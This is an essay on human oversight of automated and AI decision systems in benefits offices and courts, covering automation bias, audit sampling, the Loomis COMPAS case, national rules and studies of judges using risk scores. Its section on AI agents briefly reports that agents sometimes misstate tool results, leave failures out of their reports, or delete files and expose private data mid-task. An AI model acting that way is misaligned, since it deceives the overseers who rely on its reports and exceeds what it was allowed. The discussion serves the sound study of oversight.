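New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about two million injury claims a year, planned a limit of this kind in 2018. Its software could accept simple claims but could not decline any, and it passed the rest to staff. Nobody therefore had to monitor it for wrongful refusals. It could still accept claims it should not have, but that would not harm the claimant. The benefits agency could do the same by letting its system clear claims but never suspend them.

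Limits set in advance probably wouldn't satisfy Article 14 on their own, since overseers must also be able to monitor and interrupt the system. Baum and Laux recommend several layers of oversight, with one person watching individual decisions, another looking for patterns and a third checking compliance with the law. This is especially useful when the person watching the decisions also takes part in them, because she may find it hard to criticize her own work.

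### Why people watch reliable systems badly

The first timing is useful only if the supervisor is paying attention, and he probably won't be. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. He also can't check the computer's decisions as it makes them if it works faster and weighs more factors than he can. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Green raised this problem of relying on people to check a system bought to outperform them, and it gets worse as the supervisor's investigative skills fade from lack of use.

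Decades of research on pilots, ship crews, drivers and plant operators show that people detect failures better in systems that fail often. When a system almost always works, they come to assume that it doesn't need watching and turn their attention to other tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey found this complacency mainly among people doing several tasks at once, as most supervisors do. The danger is therefore greatest with a system that is good but not excellent, because people stay alert when a system is poor, and a nearly perfect system does little harm even if nobody is watching.

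Improving a system can then achieve less than the agency expects. Suppose the system makes 100 wrong suspensions a month and its monitors catch 60, so 40 claimants lose money. The provider halves the errors to 50, but the monitors, who now seldom find any, catch only 10. As a result, 40 claimants still lose money.

Researchers have tested some remedies, with mixed results. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey do not consider this conclusive. They also report that extended practice does not eliminate complacency, and that a second monitor may add little because people tend to put in less effort when they share a task.

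A more promising idea is to insert deliberate errors so that the supervisor always has something to find. This makes the system seem less reliable than it is, and people monitor a system better when it seems less reliable. The idea needs more testing, and the agency would have to make sure that the inserted errors never stopped a real claimant's payment.

Most of this evidence comes from cockpits, vehicles and control rooms, where a lapse of a few seconds can be fatal. Work in a benefits office is slower, and a supervisor there can take breaks. But a screen of fraud flags is hardly more interesting than an instrument panel, and the supervisor may have to watch it for years.

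### Checking thirty files

The supervisor could check a few flagged files thoroughly instead of trying to watch everything. If he picks *n* files at random and a share *p* of all flags is wrong, the chance that he picks at least one wrong flag is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 30 files, the chance is about 96% if 10% of flags are wrong, but only 26% if 1% are. At the 1% rate, he would need to check 299 files to have a 95% chance of including an error.

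A supervisor who checks 30 files a week at the 1% rate will therefore find no errors in about three weeks out of four. That doesn't mean the system makes no errors, but he may well start checking less carefully.

The calculation assumes that the monitor recognises every wrong flag he sees. If he recognises only 30% of them, like the imaginary gatekeeping caseworker, his chance of finding one falls to about 60% at the higher error rate and 9% at the lower. He should therefore spend as long on each file as a real investigation takes, and ask claimants for documents the system never had.

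Noticing that a system has become worse is harder than noticing that it makes mistakes. Suppose the share of wrong flags rises from 10% to 20%. In a sample of 30 flags, the supervisor would expect three wrong ones before the change and six after it. If he raises the alarm at six or more, he will miss the change in about 43% of samples and raise the alarm in about 7% of samples when nothing has changed. Combining several weeks of results would help, but claimants would keep losing money in the meantime.

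A random sample can also miss a small group. If the system goes wrong only for seasonal workers, and their claims make up 2% of those flagged, more than half of samples of 30 will contain none of their claims. The supervisor can avoid this by drawing some files from each group he is worried about, but this only works for groups he has thought of.

### When the system is an AI agent

AI agents give a monitor much more to follow than fraud flags, which stay on the screen until the supervisor has time for them. Agents typically use a large language model to carry out many steps without detailed instructions. Suppose an agent investigates 1,000 claims in 20 steps each, looking up records, comparing dates and drafting letters. A supervisor who spent five seconds on each step would need nearly 28 hours to check them all.

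Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers currently build agents in ways that undermine oversight. A person monitoring an agent has to track its plans, written reasoning, tool use and exchanges with other software, some of which change or disappear while the agent works. Someone who checks only the final result may miss that the agent deleted a file or exposed private data along the way. The agent's own account may also be unreliable. Agents sometimes call tools that do not exist, misstate what a tool returned, or leave failures out of their reports.

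Many agents also ask for permission as they go, which turns the monitor into a gatekeeper for some steps. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers also assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues fear that these habits will reinforce themselves. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could shape the next model, while the people giving them lose the skill to notice problems.

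*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that takes part of its evidence from users' own accounts and studies of chatbots, so it can't establish how often people fail to catch an agent's mistakes. The problem of volume is clear enough without that evidence.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to slow users down at a few well-chosen points and to build interfaces that help them catch up when they lose track. They also want employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and make sure they maintain their job skills. These measures address attention and skill, but they would not reduce the workload of the supervisor whose daily work would take 28 hours.

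According to Mondaq, the Commission's draft guidelines treat agents that coordinate linked actions as one system if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. This would prevent providers from avoiding Article 14 by dividing the work among several agents, but it wouldn't make the agents any easier to monitor.

Baum and Laux think that monitoring agents and reviewing them afterwards may not be enough, and that limits set in advance could still work, though they have not yet fully developed the idea. One difficulty, which Mitchell and colleagues point to, is that agents are useful because they find their own way through a task, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions beforehand.

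The agency wouldn't need such a list if it limited the consequences instead of the steps. It could let an agent read records and draft letters but suspend no more than twenty payments a night. If the tax office changed its file format, twenty families, rather than thousands, would lose their payments before morning. The supervisor could first check whether the agent had reached its limit instead of trying to follow 20,000 steps.

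## The human as decision-maker advised by an algorithm

A cap of twenty suspensions a night is useful only if the law allows software to suspend payments. Often the statute gives the decision to an official or a judge, and the software may only advise. The benefits caseworker would then have to decide for herself whether each claimant keeps the payment, treating the software's flag as one item in the file. Courts have rules about how such a person must decide, most of which predate the software.

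### Discretion belongs to a person

Discretion is the power to choose between several lawful outcomes. A legislature that gives it to an official expects her to use it, and common-law courts can set her decision aside if she has handed the choice to someone else or committed herself in advance to a rigid rule, which lawyers call fettering. In the leading English case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the ministry had a policy of refusing investment grants for items costing less than £25, and British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords let the refusal stand, holding that an authority with many applications may follow a policy, even a very precise one, as long as it will still listen to an applicant who has something new to say.

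A score threshold works much like the £25 limit. The caseworker may normally suspend payments above a certain score, but she must be ready to hear why a particular claimant is different. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses a book by the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng, who thinks British and Australian courts could use this doctrine against officials who over-rely on technology, and who notes that American law has no such doctrine.

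Australian courts go further and ask what the decision-maker actually considered. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a minister had to consider representations about land that First Nations women held sacred and a developer wanted to build on. The Federal Court held that relying on a summary of the representations, as he had done, was not enough. Staff could help him find the facts and arguments, but one judge wrote that the minister "cannot simply rely on an assessment of their worth made by others". A caseworker who read only an AI summary of a claimant's letter would face the same objection, at least where a statute gave her a similar duty.

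The time an official spends on a case can be evidence of whether they considered it properly. In *Carrascalao* (2017), the same court found that an immigration minister could not have properly considered two visa cases, with more than 700 pages of material, in 43 minutes. Usually there is no record of the time spent. Pasquale cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who considered "thoughtfulness audits" to catch rubber-stamping but had reservations, because thoughtfulness is hard to define and verify, and even random audits cost money.

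A test based on an official's thinking can also hurt the person it is supposed to protect. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum. After he paid, the tax office said nobody had decided to waive the interest. Most of the judges agreed, reasoning that a decision normally required someone to reach a conclusion by thinking about it, which the official who produced the letter had not done. The dissenting judge thought the law had to adapt to automated decisions. His argument was stronger on fairness, because the taxpayer could not have known how the office had produced its letter.

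### Reasons, and who thinks of them

Officials and judges usually have to explain their decisions. American courts, for instance, require an agency to connect the facts it found with the choice it made. This duty serves the justificatory purpose of human involvement and gives an appeal court reasons to review. Until recently, writing plausible reasons took some thought about the case, but generative AI can now supply them along with the result.

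According to reports that Pasquale quotes, Nevada planned to use a Google system to advise referees in appeals over unemployment benefits. The system would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would then sign or revise the ruling. The state expected the time per ruling to fall from three hours to five minutes. The referee would formally remain the decision-maker, but five minutes is hardly enough to read a transcript, so she would depend on the system's account of what the witnesses said.

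An error in that account could be difficult to undo, because the reviewing court may not substitute its own judgement for the referee's. Courts defer on facts and witness credibility because they assume that someone weighed the evidence. If nobody did, the claimant has been denied a proper hearing, and the court's deference also denies her most of the benefit of an appeal.

Pasquale also argues more broadly that a legal opinion should reflect intellectual and emotional engagement with the case, which software can only simulate. He wants courts to revive the doctrines that require decision-makers to think, but he exempts simple, low-stakes decisions, such as ticketing a driver filmed running a red light. His argument about appeals is stronger than the one about emotion, because an overworked referee might not feel much for the claimant either.

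In the United States, automation may weaken the reasons for giving agencies discretion. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron 2021) starts from the usual justification that legislatures delegate power to agencies because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses to assess disabled people's need for home care. The algorithm cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". In court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked and that in many instances they lacked the expertise to detect its errors. Calo and Citron argue that an agency that gives up its expertise undermines the case for its own authority. They would keep both agencies and software, but recommend that agencies choose tools that add to their abilities.

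### The Loomis case

The best-known judgment on algorithmic advice to a judge is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing included an assessment by COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending on a scale from one to ten. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its measures, which cover pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending.

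The report warned that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The trial judge nevertheless told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

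Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process for three reasons. He couldn't check its accuracy, because the company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret. The score described a group of similar offenders, but he had a right to an individual sentence. It also took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It said that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that judges could arrive at an individual sentence by weighing the score with other information. It also said that including sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him.

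The court did restrict how judges may use the scores.

| A judge may use the score to help | A judge may not use the score |
|---|---|
| Divert a low-risk offender from prison | To determine whether to imprison someone |
| Assess whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community | As the determinative factor in that assessment |
| Set the terms of probation and supervision | To determine how severe the sentence is |

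The two columns are hard to apply together. Diverting someone from prison is a decision about whether to imprison him, and so, in practice, is deciding that he can't safely live in the community. The court seems to have meant that a score may contribute to such decisions but must never determine them. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to say that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, because the majority had used the two words interchangeably. But if a judge gives a score any weight, it will sometimes determine the outcome, because in some cases everything else is evenly balanced.

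The court added two procedural duties. The judge must explain which factors other than the score independently support the sentence. The report must list the limits on using COMPAS and warn the judge of five things: the method is secret; the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals; some studies suggest the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk; nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population; and its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

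Loomis still lost. The trial judge said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. The judge's statement is weak evidence, because a judge defending his own sentence has an obvious reason to say this, and he may sincerely believe it even if the score influenced him.

The method also remained secret. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the court never addressed Loomis's inability to find out how much each of his answers counted. Justice Abrahamson recalled that the judges themselves had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had refused to let the tool's maker file a brief, although it "needed all the help it could get". She wanted trial judges to discuss the tool's strengths and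 weaknesses on the record, which would at least have shown whether they had understood the warnings.

Green objects that the court recognised the dangers of risk scores but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them, which eased the court's worries without reducing the harm. *State v. Loomis*, a comment on the case in the Harvard Law Review, is also sceptical, arguing that the warnings give no indication of how serious the criticisms of COMPAS are and that judges are poorly equipped to work this out themselves.

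### Whether the warnings work

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the court's remedy on 878 Americans who had served on juries. Participants saw a machine prediction, with or without the warnings, and decided whether to grant bail in fifty real cases. The researchers knew whether each defendant had reoffended within two years.

The warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely a defendant was to reoffend, and how confident they felt. They did not change the bail decisions or make participants better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. According to the summary published by Max Planck Law, simpler language made essentially no difference, and neither did telling participants that the machine's accuracy was low. When the researchers then combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct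 answers, participants followed the advice less often, but they became especially likely to reject it when it was closer to the truth.

A warning that applies to every score can't help a judge identify the wrong ones. She can discount all the scores, including the accurate ones, or use them as before. To find the wrong ones, she needs information about the case that the tool didn't use, as the child welfare workers in Allegheny County had.

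Bail and sentencing are different decisions, and judges, unlike jurors, see many such reports and may learn from them. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) makes the related point that the many experiments asking lay people only to predict reoffending show general patterns, but their participants don't make decisions. Warnings may also work better in other settings. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that a warning made people less likely to acquire an AI system's bias. However, Wisconsin has no good evidence that its own warnings work.

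### Three ways to reserve decisions for people

In Loomis, the court let the algorithm advise on almost anything but tried to control how much weight the advice carried. Finland, Canada and Italy have set quite different limits on what a machine may decide.

Finland limits automation according to the kind of judgement a decision requires. Since 2023, its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to automate a decision only if no part of it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the parts that do. The authority must determine in advance which types of case qualify. The software must apply rules that people have set beforehand, which excludes systems that learn rules from data. The person affected must generally be able to request a free review by a human, unless the decision gave her what she asked for.

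Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, bases the required human involvement on how serious a system's likely effects are. It covers systems that make administrative decisions and those that only support an official who makes them. The department answers a questionnaire that places its system on one of four levels, from level I, where the likely effects are small, brief and reversible, to level IV, where they are very serious and irreversible. Systems at levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and people must be involved at specified points in the process. Requirements for outside review and for explaining decisions also increase with the level.

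After a 2015 school reform, Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts across the country. Some ended up far from home in places they had not asked for, while lower-ranked colleagues got posts they wanted, and nobody could explain why. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, welcomed the use of algorithms for large, standardised procedures but treated the algorithm as a legal rule written in mathematical form. The ministry therefore had to make it knowable, including who wrote it, what data it used and how it ranked priorities, and judges had to be able to review it in full.

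The court had said in its April ruling that software should have no discretion. In December 2019 it saw no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions, but it set further conditions. A human in the process must be able to check the automated decision and confirm or refute it, an arrangement the court called "human in the loop". It also held that a software company could not use confidentiality to prevent people from learning how the algorithm worked, a point on which Loomis had lost in Wisconsin.

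Two hypothetical cases show how far the Finnish and Canadian rules differ. If a computer calculates a ruinous tax bill by arithmetic alone, Finland allows the automation because the decision requires no judgment, while Canada might require a human because of the amount. If someone asks an office to waive a ten-euro fee because of hardship, Finland requires an official to consider the request, while a Canadian department could probably let software decide.

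The Finnish line seems better at protecting discretion, and the Canadian one at directing officials' time to the people who have most to lose. Each has a weakness in how systems are classified. A Finnish authority can overlook unusual claimants when it decides that a type of case needs no individual consideration. A Canadian department assesses its own system and saves money if it rates the system level II.

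Finland's rule also doesn't say how far an official may follow a score when she makes the decision. Canada's rule covers advisory systems, so it at least requires departments to assess and explain them, but the final decision can still be made by an official who accepts every recommendation. Any of the three countries would need something like the old doctrines on discretion to deal with such an official.

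### Judges who get help

Many lawyers who oppose robot judges are content for AI to assist human ones. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, explains why combining the two looks like an obvious improvement. Human judges are expensive, slow and inconsistent. One study she cites found that juvenile judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. Software is cheap and consistent, but it is brittle, meaning it can't step outside its instructions, as a human judge can, when a case is unlike those it was built for.

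Crootof doubts that it would work so neatly, partly for the reasons that apply to any list of what humans and machines do well. She also sees a problem specific to common law, where judges develop the rules as they decide cases. Once programmers translate a rule into software, the rule becomes harder to change. If judges then start from the software's answer, fewer of them will try a new interpretation, and the law may stagnate even if each judgment looks reasonable.

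Some critics conclude that assistance can be worse than open delegation. A legislature that delegates small claims to a machine knows that it has done so, and can demand testing, publish the error rate and provide an appeal. If a judge signs the machine's drafts, the same system may escape that scrutiny because a human is formally in charge. This argument is persuasive for tools that draft judgments or recommend outcomes. It applies much less to transcription or anonymising published rulings, where software can take over the whole task and nobody needs to present the work as a judge's. Summaries are harder to classify, because summarising a 200-page expert report involves choices about what matters, and a judge who reads only the summary is in the position of the minister in *Tickner*.

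The AI Act broadly follows this division. It classifies systems as high-risk if courts use them to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case, but not systems that only help with administration. Its preamble says that AI may support judges but that humans must make the final decision.

Courts have meanwhile had to deal with AI tools that judges open in a browser. In a UNESCO survey of 563 people working in justice systems in 96 countries, 44% had used AI tools for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training. In response, UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2025) set out fifteen principles, including human oversight. Under these guidelines, AI may assist but must not replace a judge's own reasoning, and judges should know a tool's limits and verify its output. The guidance for judges in England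 and Wales, first issued in December 2023 and revised since, is more concrete. It accepts AI for summarising text or drafting emails, advises against it for legal analysis and for research that the judge can't verify, and states that judges are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name.

Making a person responsible for a decision does not guarantee that anyone checks the algorithm's output. Pasquale mentions two American federal judges whose staff used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants. The errors reached the published orders even though both judges had assistants between them and the software.

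In 2024 Colombia's Constitutional Court considered when a judge's use of a chatbot becomes unlawful. A judge in Cartagena had questioned ChatGPT while ruling that an autistic child's insurer should cover his treatment without extra charges, and had quoted the answers in his judgment. The court found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached and reasoned his decision before he consulted the chatbot. As in Loomis, the tool was acceptable because it had supposedly not affected the decision. Advice that cannot affect a decision is of little use to a judge, and the rule rewards judges who say they sought advice only after deciding.

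### What happened when judges saw scores

Courts have tried to keep scores from influencing judges too much, and economists and statisticians have studied how much influence the scores have. Researchers can measure whether judges follow the score, whether their decisions change, and whether the changes are improvements. Studies often report one of the first two measures, but only the third bears on accuracy.

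Decision-makers who agree with a tool equally often can differ widely in accuracy. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi used cases in which COMPAS was right slightly more than 65% of the time. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with such tools in about 10% of cases. Suppose a judge predicts the same yes-or-no outcome as a tool that is right 65% of the time, and that she agrees with it in 90% of cases and overrides it in the other 10%. She is right 75% of the time if all her overrides correct errors, 62% if she overrides at random, and 55% if she overrides only correct predictions.

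Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing statewide in 2002. The legislature wanted to divert the least dangerous quarter of prison-bound drug and property offenders to other punishments. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, used court records to study what changed. Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac detected no fall in reoffending or imprisonment.

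One reason is that judges kept making exceptions for young defendants. Youth is among the best predictors of reoffending, so young defendants got high scores. But judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, because a young person seems less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac calculated that strict adherence to the tool would have reduced imprisonment overall but sent many more young people to prison. The judges' departures from the tool look more like a proper use of discretion than like the mistakes they would be counted as in a study of predictions alone, since a sentence has purposes other than preventing the next crime. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had made the same point when it said risk scores were poorly suited to deciding the length of a sentence.

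### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Comparing records from before and after a reform can mislead if something else changed at the same time. To avoid this problem, Imai, Jiang and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023). They tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses ten factors, including age but not race or sex, to predict whether an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. In a random half of 1,891 first hearings, the judge received the assessment before deciding whether to release the person on a signed promise or demand cash bail.

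Providing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how arrested people later behaved. The assessment may have led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky, but Imai and colleagues presented these findings as preliminary.

A follow-up, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), examined whether the decisions became more accurate. It counted a decision as correct if the judge released on a signature someone who would not misbehave, or demanded cash from someone who would have misbehaved if released that way. Accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a person held on cash bail would have done if released on a signature.

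Randomisation avoids this problem when comparing the two groups. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, of whom an unknown number *N* would have behaved well if released on a signature. The cases were assigned at random, so *N* should be about the same in both groups. If the judge releases 600 of these people without the score and 620 with it, she has wrongly demanded cash from *N* − 600 people in the first group and *N* − 620 in the second. The difference is 20 whatever *N* is. The study could only calculate a range for how well the tool would do on its own, because the tool would have released some people whom the judge did not.

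The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations in about 70% of cases without the assessment and about 75% with it. Accuracy did not improve significantly, so an agency that measured success by agreement would have reported progress that the accuracy results did not support.

When the tool's recommendation differed from the judge's decision, the recommendation was usually harsher. In 20.7% of all cases decided without the assessment, the judge released someone on a signature bond when the tool would have recommended cash bail. The study estimates that the tool alone generally did worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw its assessment. This result comes from one tool in one county, but it is evidence against assuming that an algorithm must be more accurate than the person it advises.

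In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in another American court system, where judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. Their findings were less favourable to judges. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked and were less swayed by striking but uninformative details.

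The two findings are compatible because the tools, courts and comparisons differ, but they make it hard to defend a general rule about how much weight judges should give to scores. Telling judges to follow the tool more closely would have improved the decisions of most judges in the second study, worsened those of the best judges, and probably worsened decisions in Dane County.

### When two heads are worse than the better one

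*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the review that Wilson and colleagues cite, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, humans and AI working together did better than humans alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small effect.

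On average, people perform better with decision support than without it, but the combination performs worse than the better of the human or the algorithm alone. Companies selling these tools tend to cite the first comparison, and critics the second. The first is relevant to a court that has ruled out letting the algorithm decide, while the second matters to a legislature still choosing between a human, an algorithm and a combination of the two.

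The average effect varied with whether the humans or the AI performed better alone. When the humans were better, adding the AI improved on their results, but when the AI was better, adding humans made the results worse than the AI's alone. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to accept advice about it. The losses also occurred mainly in decision tasks, such as classifying images or making forecasts. Combinations did better when people created something, although few of the experiments tested this. Most of the tasks that the law assigns to officials are decision tasks.

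The experiments measured performance on tasks whose answers researchers could score. They did not measure whether a person had a hearing, whether the reasons made sense to her or whether mercy was appropriate. A legislature could accept some loss of accuracy to secure those things, as long as it did so knowingly and the official really provided them.

Advice can also change which considerations people think matter. Government Technology reported on an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people who saw risk predictions gave more priority to reducing risk when they made pretrial decisions. A judge is supposed to balance public safety against the liberty of a defendant who has not been convicted. If she sees a number for the risk to public safety but none for the defendant's liberty, she may give safety more weight without disagreeing with anything in the law.

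Showing the score less often might help. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, designed a system that gives advice only when it is likely to improve the person's decision. In a large experiment, people who used it made significantly better decisions than people who always received advice. In court, this design would create a new problem, because a defendant whose judge saw a score could ask why the system gave advice in his case, and the judge would need an answer before she could give full reasons for her decision.

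## The competence and authority the human needs

In the bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, only about one judge in ten did better than the algorithm when overriding it. A law that simply requires a human in the decision doesn't distinguish that judge from the other nine. Ida Koivisto, a professor of public law at the University of Helsinki, sees such laws as part of a wider shift away from public law's tradition of giving power to judges, tax inspectors or doctors, whose authority comes from education, office or profession. Technology law now gives power to "humans", apparently mainly because they are not machines.

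Koivisto calls humans in the loop "new humans", according to Leiden University's *Humans as a Legal Technology* (2026), a report on a lecture she gave there. She thinks the concept was borrowed from the language of technology and fits badly into law, and that lawyers assume too readily that humans are superior. She would treat software, the work of officials and even their mindsets as legal technologies. Many officials would dislike the label, but the idea is useful. An agency normally specifies what its software must do and tests it before relying on it, and it could do the same for the caseworker who checks the software.

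### What newer rules require of the person

Koivisto's description fits the older rules best. Article 22 of the GDPR provides for human intervention but does not specify who is fit to intervene, and only the 2018 guidelines added competence and authority. Newer rules mention both, mostly without defining them.

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This complements Article 14(4), which requires the provider to supply a system that people can oversee. Like the other high-risk duties, the deployer's duty will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

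Much depends on the word "necessary", which the Act doesn't define. The Act also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight, and the benefits agency might argue that this lets it decide how many files a caseworker must clear. That argument seems weak if the workload leaves her no time to read the files, because she has then hardly received the necessary support, but a court would have to decide.

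The Act's AI literacy duty covers more people but requires less of them. The original Article 4, in effect from February 2025, required providers and deployers to do their best to give staff a sufficient understanding of AI, taking into account what staff already knew and where they used the system. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that governments only encourage such training. Even in its strictest form, the duty would not produce a good fraud reviewer, because a caseworker could learn what training data is and still not know that employers sometimes pay wages months late.

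An April 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to train the people who work with "high-impact" AI and to provide suitable human oversight. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for federal decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies largely decide for themselves what oversight is suitable.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers digital labour platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery companies, goes further. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under Article 10, platforms must have enough staff to oversee automated decisions about workers and to evaluate their effects at least every two years. These staff must have the competence, training and authority for the job, including authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline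 or otherwise mistreat them for doing it. A human must also make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.

Uber lost the account-closure case in Amsterdam partly because it could not show what its reviewers in Kraków knew. The directive requires platforms to have qualified reviewers whether or not a driver sues. It also gives reviewers some protection if their managers object to them repeatedly clearing drivers the software has flagged, though a reviewer who loses her job might find it hard to prove that this was the reason.

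None of these texts explains what competence consists of, and even California's three-part definition mainly describes what a reviewer must do with an output. Two data protection bodies have given more practical advice. In 2025 the EDPS listed a dozen wrong assumptions about automated decisions and the people who oversee them, including that overseers know what to do and are able and free to do it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns this advice into a self-assessment for EU institutions, though it is not meant as a formal test of compliance.

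In March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation on a draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which grouped the requirements under four headings: the human, technology and design, process, and governance. The authority published the final guidance on 23 July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the guidance has four pillars and calls for manageable workloads, genuine authority to override decisions, and monitoring of override rates. The guidance doesn't settle what counts as a "decision" or a "substantial" effect, as the authority acknowledged in its press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

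### Four parts of competence

A competent caseworker knows the field and the system, has access to the facts of the case, and has time to use them. If any one of these is missing, the others can be useless.

For her, knowledge of the field means knowing benefits law and what fraud and honest mistakes look like in practice. A good test of this, included in the Dutch draft, is whether she could make the decision without the algorithm. If she couldn't, she has little basis for disagreeing with it.

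Experts can also be misled by a system's errors. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they took to be an AI system. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced the accuracy of both experienced and inexperienced radiologists. An agency therefore can't assume that twenty years of fraud work will protect a caseworker from automation bias.

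The caseworker needs to know such things as which data the system uses, how often it is wrong and whom it tends to flag wrongly, but doesn't need to be able to build it. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, however, someone who has no insight into how an algorithm reaches its results would have to redo the whole assessment to weigh a result. Judges and police officers in the Basque Country had this problem with a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. Many reportedly lacked the training to interpret its scores and were unsure how much weight to give them, and some followed them uncritically.

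Explanations on the screen may help, but they can also mislead. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, which the EDPS also describes, the clinicians chose treatments significantly less accurately when wrong antidepressant recommendations came with explanations that were limited but easy to understand. At the benefits agency, "flagged because declared income differs from tax records" only describes a mismatch, which a late payment or a typing error could have caused, but it might sound like a reason to suspect fraud.

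Training on known failures is probably more useful than a general lecture on AI. The EDPS cites research in which people who had encountered a system's failures during training later showed less automation bias. The agency could collect fifty wrong flags from the previous year and have new caseworkers work out what went wrong in each. Some training may already be legally required. The Dutch draft cites an Austrian judgment that requires an organisation to train and instruct its reviewers not to accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

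In some fields nobody can master both the substance of the decisions and the algorithm. The Dutch authority then suggests a "team in the loop", in which decision-makers work with technical colleagues. This makes sense in a hospital, but in a benefits office the technician might never see the files, and the caseworker might not recognise a technical fault as something to report. Someone would have to go through a few odd cases with both of them regularly.

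Child welfare workers in Allegheny County were able to catch wrong scores because they had access to the facts of the case. The Dutch draft gives simpler examples of errors that are obvious to anyone who has the missing fact. One algorithm treats an unusually high amount as a sign of fraud, but a person sees that someone misplaced a comma. Another draws the wrong conclusion from an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. A third marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment.

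Under the Dutch draft, an organisation should therefore find out whether its reviewers have more information than the algorithm, and if they don't, whether they can get it. But asking a claimant for documents may frighten her, and data protection law limits what the agency may collect. The EDPS checklist also recommends hiding sensitive data that a reviewer doesn't strictly need. It is hard to decide in advance what a reviewer needs. A gap in someone's earnings may look suspicious until the reviewer learns about a stay in hospital, the kind of detail a cautious designer would hide.

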